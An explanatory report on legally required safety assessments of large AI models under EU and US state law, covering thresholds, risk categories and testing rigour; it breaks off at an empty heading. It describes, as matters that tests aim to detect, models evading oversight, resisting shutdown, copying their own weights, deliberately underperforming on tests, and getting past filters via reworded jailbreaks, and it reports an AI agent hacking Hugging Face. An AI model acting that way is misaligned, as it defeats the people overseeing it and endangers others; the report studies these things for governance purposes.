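# Required safety and reliability assessments of large general-purpose AI models: what they test and how results are reported

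## What are these assessments, and which developers must carry them out?

Required safety and reliability assessments of AI models are tests and risk reviews that a developer must by law carry out and report on to a public authority, the public, or both. They cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and apply mostly to the largest. The main worry is large-scale harm, such as from a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. As of December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ in how far they prescribe the testing itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers to run evaluations, while California's law mainly requires them to publish and follow a safety framework (a written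 policy on which risks they test for and what they do about them).

### General-purpose models and the companies behind them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. One language model may draft contracts for a law firm, write code for a bank and answer patients' questions in a health app. The AI Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" but gives no way of measuring that. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, additions and multiplications done by a computer) and if it can produce text or speech, or can produce images or video from a written prompt. Training a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training)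 on a large amount of data takes roughly this much computation.

The rule has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not meet the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, and in exceptional cases a model below 10^23 FLOP is included because it handles a wide range of tasks well.

The duty to test falls on the developer because the companies that build products are badly placed to do the job alone. A bank that rents a language model for customer service knows how it will use the model, but it has not seen the training data and usually cannot change the model's inner workings. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, such companies need the developer's understanding of the model both to build on it and to meet their own legal duties. Also, if a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, every product that uses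 it starts out with that ability, and testing the model once takes less work than testing a thousand products. Product companies still have duties under the AI Act, which sets separate rules for finished applications depending on their purpose.

The Act makes the "provider" responsible, meaning anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the threshold as one third of the computing resources that went into the original.

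Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models, must meet the strictest duties even if they publish the model under a free licence. Developers who publish other models under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission's questions and answers support this view, because their exception for models used in purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk.

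### Evaluation, risk assessment, audit and incident report

People use "assessment" loosely for several activities that the laws treat separately. The central provision of the EU Act, *Article 55* (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), has separate paragraphs on model evaluation, assessing and reducing risks, serious incidents, and cybersecurity.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers ask a model two hundred questions about virology laboratory work and compare its score with those of trained virologists. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm.

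In a risk assessment, the developer uses results like these to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If the model outscores the virologists, its developer has to consider who can open an account, how many dangerous questions its filters stop, and how much a would-be attacker could learn from a textbook anyway. Two developers with identical test scores could reasonably reach different conclusions.

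An audit examines the developer. For example, if a developer's safety framework commits it to running a biology test before every release, an outside firm might ask to see the dated test records for the last three releases. Article 55 does not require developers to commission an audit.

Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reporting duties exist to bring such events to a regulator's attention.

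It matters which of these a developer has done, because a company can run excellent evaluations and still draw a careless conclusion from them. An auditor can also confirm that every promised test took place without noticing that the tests were too easy.

### Safety, security and reliability

In this field, safety concerns harm the model causes, such as giving a user dangerous medical advice or deleting files it was supposed to sort. Security means protecting the model from theft and tampering, for instance by an intruder who copies its parameters or adds corrupted examples to its training data. It also includes resisting misuse, as when a fraudster tries to persuade the model to help with something it would normally refuse.

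A model is reliable if it behaves as intended across repeated tries, changed wording and real conditions of use. A model that gives the correct drug dose nine times and a wrong one the tenth time is unreliable, even though nobody has attacked it and it usually does no harm. Reliability problems can also be security problems. If a model refuses a dangerous request only nine times in ten, an attacker can get an answer by repeating the request.

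The EU provision, Article 55, mostly concerns safety and security. It aims evaluations at systemic risks and requires cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it has no separate duty on reliability. These assessments therefore probably do not cover an occasional wrong dose, unless such errors could add up to large-scale harm.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and translators have to pick one. The title of one Chinese standard for generative AI services has been translated both as "basic safety requirements" and as "basic security requirements". A Chinese document on "AI security" may therefore cover harmful output, hacking, or both, and readers have to check its contents to find out which.

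### How the laws pick out the models

Legislators wanted the heaviest duties to fall on the most capable models. In the EU, under *Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard changes as the technology advances. To make it workable, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

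A developer can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, or will cross it, and may include arguments that the model is an exception, supported by actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer. They also rule out the argument that the developer's safeguards have already made the model safe, on the ground that the risk still exists and someone must keep managing it. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

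The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The first criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex 13* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of computation. The Commission's questions and answers mention others, including capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

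In the US, the California and New York laws set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and reserve their heavier duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A young company that has raised enough money for one very large training run but sells little therefore avoids the heavier duties. The EU has no revenue test, so its rules cover a small firm with a large enough model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, had already used the 10^26 figure for federal reporting. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) compares that order with the AI Act and notes that the EU's lower threshold would bring more models under testing. The EU threshold also covers more models than the state laws' threshold does.

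### A worked example

For a common type of large language model, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that developers split their training text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct it.

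| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

With 15 trillion training tokens, a model crosses the EU threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the US threshold at about 1.1 trillion. Compute also depends on the number of tokens, so a developer who trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would also pass 10^25 FLOP. A firm modifying the 400-billion-parameter model could use up to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the original, before it took on a developer's duties.

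The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the number of active parameters gives a better estimate. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In the guidelines' example, a chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. At this rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error.

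Deciding which computation to count toward the total is partly a matter of judgement. The general rule in the guidelines is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10 for training, the computation used to write all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Computation used for evaluations, red-teaming, or failed experiments that only taught the researchers something does not count. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's output, the developer may also leave out the computation that trained the larger model.

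### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The case for using compute as the threshold is practical. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily before training begins because they have to book the chips. A capability test requires a model to test and some agreement on what to ask it. Compute is also expensive, so few developers reach the threshold. The Commission's questions and answers from early 2025 put the cost of a training run at the EU threshold at tens of millions of euros. The guidelines describe compute as "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present.

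The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The wide range shows how hard the trend is to measure. Even at the low end, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later, far below the threshold.

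Models also improve after training, and the thresholds do not account for this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes developers getting more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or connecting it to tools and memory. In the paper's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that does more computation per question. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose, typically takes under 1 percent of the compute used in the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That work also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The rule on distillation adds to the problem, since a small model can inherit much of a large one's ability without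 the large one's training compute counting toward its total.

Governments and companies have mostly complained that the EU threshold covers too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold, which dates from 2023, within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the reliance on a single quantity, which it sees as a departure from the Act's original, technology-neutral design.

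No single threshold can fix both problems, because they require opposite changes. Raising the threshold would relieve developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models.

Defenders of the thresholds reply that the EU does not rely on a single number. The Commission can designate a strong model that used little compute, and a developer can argue that a weak model above the threshold should be excluded. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. Ansari criticises the thresholds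 but accepts compute as a useful first screen.

The reply is sound as a matter of law, but the Commission has been slow to act. It planned to brief EU governments on an update in September 2025, and an internal note from early 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the same note lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, which bear directly on models that the compute threshold misses. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July 2026 keeps the figure of 10^25. The reply also does little to defend the American laws, since California's gives no agency the power to designate a model below the threshold.

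The dispute changes little for the best-known developers. According to the Commission, as cited by Smith and colleagues, the EU threshold already covered OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023. The uncertain cases are companies somewhat behind the leaders, whose models may be cheap to train and nearly as capable.

### From pledges to laws

The first commitments were voluntary. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in May 2024 sixteen companies from several countries promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order, leaving the United States without a federal reporting rule. In July 2025 the EU issued its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. The Act's duties for general-purpose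 models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. California's law and South Korea's AI Basic Act both took effect in January 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. European technical standards for these models do not yet exist, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated in 2026).

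## Which risks must the assessments cover?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to test the most advanced models for systemic risks, but it does not list those risks. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four that companies signing the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other systemic risks. California, New York and Illinois define the risks more narrowly, with a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

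Companies that do not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour regulators will want from these companies too.

### How a signatory draws up its list

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory starts by compiling a long list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models.

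The developer then narrows the list. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Other characteristics strengthen the case, such as harm that happens fast or cannot be undone. The developer also looks at where each risk comes from. An appendix lists 14 capabilities (such as hacking and automating AI research), 10 tendencies (such as discriminatory bias and resistance to having its goals changed) and 13 features of the model and its setting (such as access to tools and the number of users).

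Suppose a developer is deciding whether to assess its model for discrimination in hiring. Thousands of employers might screen applicants with products built on the model, so a bias could spread widely. But much weaker models also rank applicants unfairly, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and exclude it without running any tests. A developer that expects its model to run whole recruitment processes unaided might reasonably include it.

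The four specified risks do not go through this filter. A signatory has to include them whatever it thinks of its own model.

Measure 2.2 requires the developer to write scenarios describing how each risk on the final list could lead to harm. The developer decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are "appropriate". The scenarios affect how the model is then tested. If one involves a well-funded criminal group, for example, the testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as that group could.

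### What developers measure for each of the four

For each risk, the important things to measure are what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. The table gives typical questions.

| Risk | Capability | Tendency | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Can the model bring a weapon within reach of people who could not otherwise build one? | Does it answer dangerous requests? | Do filters still block the answer after an attacker rewords the request? |
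| Loss of control | Can it copy itself, improve itself or evade oversight? | Does it deceive people or resist shutdown? | Do monitoring and isolation contain it? |
| Cyber offence | Can it find unknown software flaws and write working attacks? | Does it help attackers, or attack systems on its own? | Do identity checks and filters keep attackers out? |
| Harmful manipulation | Can it change people's beliefs over a long conversation? | Does it mislead people to reach a goal? | Do the safeguards stop someone from using it on a whole population? |

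**CBRN.** The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. This includes the risk that a model's help significantly lowers the barriers for a malicious actor. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) rated 18 models on all four risks using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. On a scale where 100 is safest, Anthropic's models scored 85.7 for CBRN, OpenAI's 82.4, Google's 60.9 and Mistral's 9.4.

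The underlying safety score measures how a model responds to harmful requests. A model that knows very little can therefore score badly by trying to help, even if its help is useless. To deal with this, the dashboard lets users combine the safety score *s* with a capability score *c*:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1. For example, a strong model might have a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and a weak one scores of 50 and 20. At w = 0, only behaviour counts, and the strong model looks safer, with 80 against 50. At w = 0.5, the order reverses, with about 57 for the strong model and 63 for the weak one, although neither model has changed. A developer therefore has to report capability and tendency separately for readers to understand the risk.

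**Loss of control** is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Tests of how a model tends to behave are especially important here, because even a very capable model poses less of a problem if it accepts correction. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. The level was similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

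Anthropic is more cautious in the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, where it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. No one could have predicted this change from a good result on the earlier automated test.

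**Cyber offence.** The Code covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Capability tests are relatively simple because an attack on a test system either works or fails. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card, which include ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser. Whether the company can safely release the model depends on its safeguards as well as its hacking ability.

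**Harmful manipulation.** This risk covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. In the index by Emmerson and colleagues, it was the lowest-scoring of the four risks for seven of the nine developers. Anthropic's models scored 59.8 and Google's 37.4. The evidence is weaker than for the other risks. The researchers reworded each test item, and a human checker found that the manipulation items were the least likely to keep their original harm. A model's written answers are also only indirect evidence of how it could affect an electorate.

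### A worked case: cyber offence

A developer preparing to release a new model must include cyber offence in its assessments. For example, it might write a scenario in which a moderately skilled criminal group rents access to the model, connects it to hacking tools, and uses it to break into the computers that run regional water supplies.

To set a measurable limit, the developer must next define risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached (Measure 4.1 of the Code). For risks outside the four, it may use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a possible cyber tier, which a model reaches when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight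 hours.

Suppose testers give the model 100 such challenges, with tools and plenty of computing time, and it solves 44. It has not reached the tier, but the Code also requires a safety margin because testers may not have brought out the model's full ability and because models improve after release. If the developer has set a margin of ten percentage points, it must treat any result above 40% as reaching the tier.

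The developer must now apply the safeguards its framework requires for that tier. In the METR template, these include identity checks on customers who want advanced hacking capabilities, and security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model. The developer also tests the safeguards. Perhaps its filters cut the number of solved challenges from 44 to 3, but a skilled tester raises it to 20 by rewording the requests. The filters would then do little to stop the criminal group in the scenario.

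According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has added classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous use. A capability test of the model without safeguards would give the same result for both, so any difference in risk has to come from the safeguards and from who has access.

Finally, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Under the Code, the estimates can be rough descriptions, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or ranges, with likelihood in percentages and severity in euros. If the developer judges the risk acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

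The Code does not set a maximum acceptable level of cyber risk. A rival could set its tier at challenges that take an expert forty hours and, if it could justify that choice, release an identical model without the extra safeguards. According to CSET, requiring developers to fix their tiers in advance offers some protection, because it makes the tiers harder to relax when a release is close. The protection is limited because a signatory may update its framework if it records what it changed and why, and a regulator would have to read that record and object to stop the change.

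### Catastrophic risk in the three states

The state laws name the harm much more precisely. In California, under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

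The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) contains the same definition, as does the engrossed text (the version with amendments written in) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor of Illinois signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. The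 Illinois duty to publish a safety framework begins in January 2028.

The 50-person threshold is lower than in earlier versions. One California draft counted only risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a State Assembly analysis. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original threshold was 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. California's legislators narrowed the bill elsewhere, adding exemptions for lawful federal activity and for information that is already public in much the same form, according to a later Assembly analysis.

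| | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property loss, in one incident |
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help with a weapon |
| Cyber | Enabling large-scale attacks, including by human attackers | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
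| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades its developer's or user's control |
| Manipulation | Always assessed | Not named |
| Crimes by a model acting alone | Not a separate category | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Other risks | The developer must look for them | None |

The least obvious difference is in the row on cyberattacks. The Code clearly covers the water-supply scenario above, in which criminals direct the model, because it includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. The state laws, as worded, probably cover the same attack if the criminals tell the model to attack and leave it to work alone, but probably not if they supervise it closely, however much damage they do. Helping someone with a biological weapon, by contrast, counts as a risk even if that person supervises every step.

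The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums from pensioners, the total could pass $1 billion without any one incident coming near it. A campaign to mislead voters would normally be excluded too, because it doesn't injure people or destroy property.

The state laws also leave more decisions about testing to the developer. A large developer must describe in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the laws don't prescribe a test for any of the listed risks.

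### Security: stolen weights and broken safeguards

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run a copy without the developer's filters or account checks. Both the EU Code and the state laws therefore include protection of the weights.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which states the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a government. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the operation. The goal must also include any other attackers the signatory expects, but the Code does not specifically require protection against foreign intelligence services.

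The Code then lists defences, such as a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, strong encryption, and background checks on staff. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code's definition of insiders also includes AI models, so developers have to guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company. One listed defence is to run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

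A model is exempt from the commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. The commitment also ends once a developer publishes the model's weights.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, come under a different part of the Code. Measure 5.1 requires safety measures to withstand attack, including by people who retrain the model to remove its refusals. Developers must test this to the extent that their decision to release the model depends on it. A company that relies on filters to stop its model from explaining how to make a pathogen therefore needs strong evidence that the filters work, while a company whose model couldn't explain this even without filters needs less.

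The state laws are less detailed on both points. A framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the laws set no minimum for how capable an attacker the protections must withstand. The laws do not mention jailbreaks, but frameworks must explain how the developer reduces catastrophic risks and uses third parties to assess whether its measures work. A developer would find that hard to do honestly without testing for jailbreaks.

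### Most everyday unreliability falls outside

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending business to run. The model found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, a newer version lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

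A business owner would call this model unreliable, but neither the four EU risks nor the state definitions cover ordinary mistakes like these. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" and a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, but only as possible sources of systemic risk. A developer therefore has to consider errors that could lead to large-scale harm, for instance because power companies use the model to control their networks, but does not have to show that the model can do arithmetic or run a shop.

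Even deadly errors may fall outside the state laws. Suppose a model used by a hospital chain miscalculates a dose and 60 patients die in one incident. That is enough deaths to meet the laws' threshold, but the model has not helped with a weapon, launched a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control, and an unintentional error is unlikely to amount to murder or assault. In the EU, a developer would find it hard to leave this scenario out when listing risks to public health, but it could argue that the danger is not specific to the most advanced models.

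How consistently the safeguards work is one kind of reliability that does matter to the four risks. Emmerson and colleagues compared each model's average score with a stricter score that counted only its worst response to each test item. The stricter scores were 14 to 37 points lower. They are probably more relevant to deliberate misuse, since an attacker can keep trying.

The AI Act deals with ordinary reliability mainly through its rules for finished products. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education and the courts, to be accurate, robust and consistent. These duties fall on the company that provides the system, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt these duties will work well for agents. Accuracy requires a right answer, and there may not be one when an agent has to balance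 efficiency, fairness and local priorities in allocating scarce housing assistance.

Model developers must also give product companies enough information to have a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limits. This could include how often the model fails at particular tasks. But according to the same paper, a developer might describe its model's strengths and add only general caveats, and a product company has few ways to demand more.

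### Should the list be narrow or broad?

The first argument for a narrow list is the severity of harms such as a biological attack, which could kill a very large number of people and could not be reversed. Developers also have limited time and few qualified testers, and in 2025 many were not testing adequately even for the worst outcomes. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A longer list could spread the same staff over more topics and make each test shallower.

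Supporters of a narrow list can also point out that other laws cover the remaining harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act was aimed at risks they leave out. The EU has separate rules on privacy and on high-risk products. Discrimination in particular depends on how a company uses a model. An employer's screening tool may be unfair because of the instructions or records the employer gives the model, and the original developer sees neither.

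Some risks are also hard to measure. Testers can count how many hacking challenges a model solves, but it is much harder to say what score on which test would make a model's effect on freedom of expression unacceptable. The Code partly accounts for this by allowing criteria other than capability tiers for risks outside the four.

Supporters of a broader list can point to the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Yet the Code makes only four risks compulsory and lets developers decide whether to add discrimination, privacy or mental health. Developers have a commercial reason to keep their lists short, since each added risk means more tests and possibly a delayed release. Gradual harm can also be very large. If a model used by hundreds of millions of people slightly worsened the mental health of one user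 in a hundred, millions would be affected, and no single incident would reveal the harm.

The argument that other rules cover these harms is also only partly right. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act does not adequately protect privacy when agents move between people's private and working lives. For example, an agent that has read its user's medical emails might mention an illness while arranging a business trip. They also find that the Act does too little to ensure that agents make fair decisions and that people have fair access to the benefits of agents. The delay to the rules for high-risk systems leaves a further gap until at least December 2027.

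For some of these harms, too, fixing the model once saves work in every product built on it. Gardhouse and colleagues apply this argument to models that can reproduce sensitive training data. It is a good argument for adding privacy leaks to the compulsory list, and perhaps effects on mental health, since these arise largely from how the model behaves in conversation. It is much weaker for hiring discrimination, where testing the model alone may reveal little about the employer's finished tool.

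## How must the tests be run, and what can their results show?

Article 55 of the AI Act gives little detail on how developers should test for the risks on their list. For companies that sign the Code of Practice, Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 require scientifically rigorous tests that bring out the model's full ability, and qualified testers with enough time, access and computing power. Even a test that meets every rule in the Code supports a narrower conclusion than its headline score suggests, partly for statistical reasons and partly because test conditions differ from real use.

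### Scientific rigour

The European Commission's Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company therefore can't defend a weak test just by showing that its rivals use it.

The developer chooses methods that suit the risk. The Code's examples include sets of questions and answers, red-teaming, simulations, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something. Some of the testing must be open-ended, with testers exploring the model without a fixed list of questions, which would reveal only the problems its writers thought of.

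Appendix 3 also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting. A biology quiz lacks it if the model saw the answers during training. The Code suggests using large enough samples, repeating the test under different conditions, reading the model's outputs and keeping test questions out of the training data. To deal with leaked questions, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators should discard a benchmark result once the benchmark's contamination score reaches 0.40.

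A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. A model that breaks into a test network with no defenders, for example, might fail against a bank's security team. The Code doesn't require the test environment to match the real world perfectly, but it suggests that developers document the differences.

A test is reproducible if other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Reproducibility does not measure how reliable the model is, and Raza and colleagues treat the two separately. If five laboratories each find that a model gives a wrong drug dose one time in ten, the result is reproducible even though the model is unreliable.

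Published results often leave out details an outsider would need to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail was missing, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

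These figures mean that the public usually can't check a developer's score. They don't show that anyone has breached the Code, because a signatory can demonstrate reproducibility by sending its data and code to the AI Office in confidence. They also cover benchmarks of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking challenge on any one try. Testers who allow one try will usually conclude that it can't solve the challenge, but a criminal would keep trying, and with 12 independent tries the model has a 72% chance of solving it at least once.

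Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Developers might give the model more computing time per question, connect it to tools, improve the prompts or train it further on the task. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code sets two minimum standards:

- Testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who would misuse the model in the developer's risk scenario.
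- They must match the model's expected use, including any tools that customers are likely to connect to it.

A developer that plans to sell the model as a coding agent therefore can't test it only as a chatbot.

The settings can greatly affect results, even on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google found this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary questions. On their strictest measure of consistency, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with almost no reasoning and 44.7% with a lot. A developer that reported only the lower figure would badly understate what its customers could get from the model.

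The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their 2025 models. OpenAI reported giving GPT-5 12 tries at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic described several methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done more than they reported, but readers cannot tell whether a low score from them reflects the model's limited ability or inadequate testing.

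The developer writes the scenarios, which weakens the rule on matching likely attackers. A company that considers only unskilled attackers can meet this minimum with simple prompts. The general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques limits this, but the AI Office would notice the problem only if it examined the scenarios as well as the scores.

### Access, staff and time

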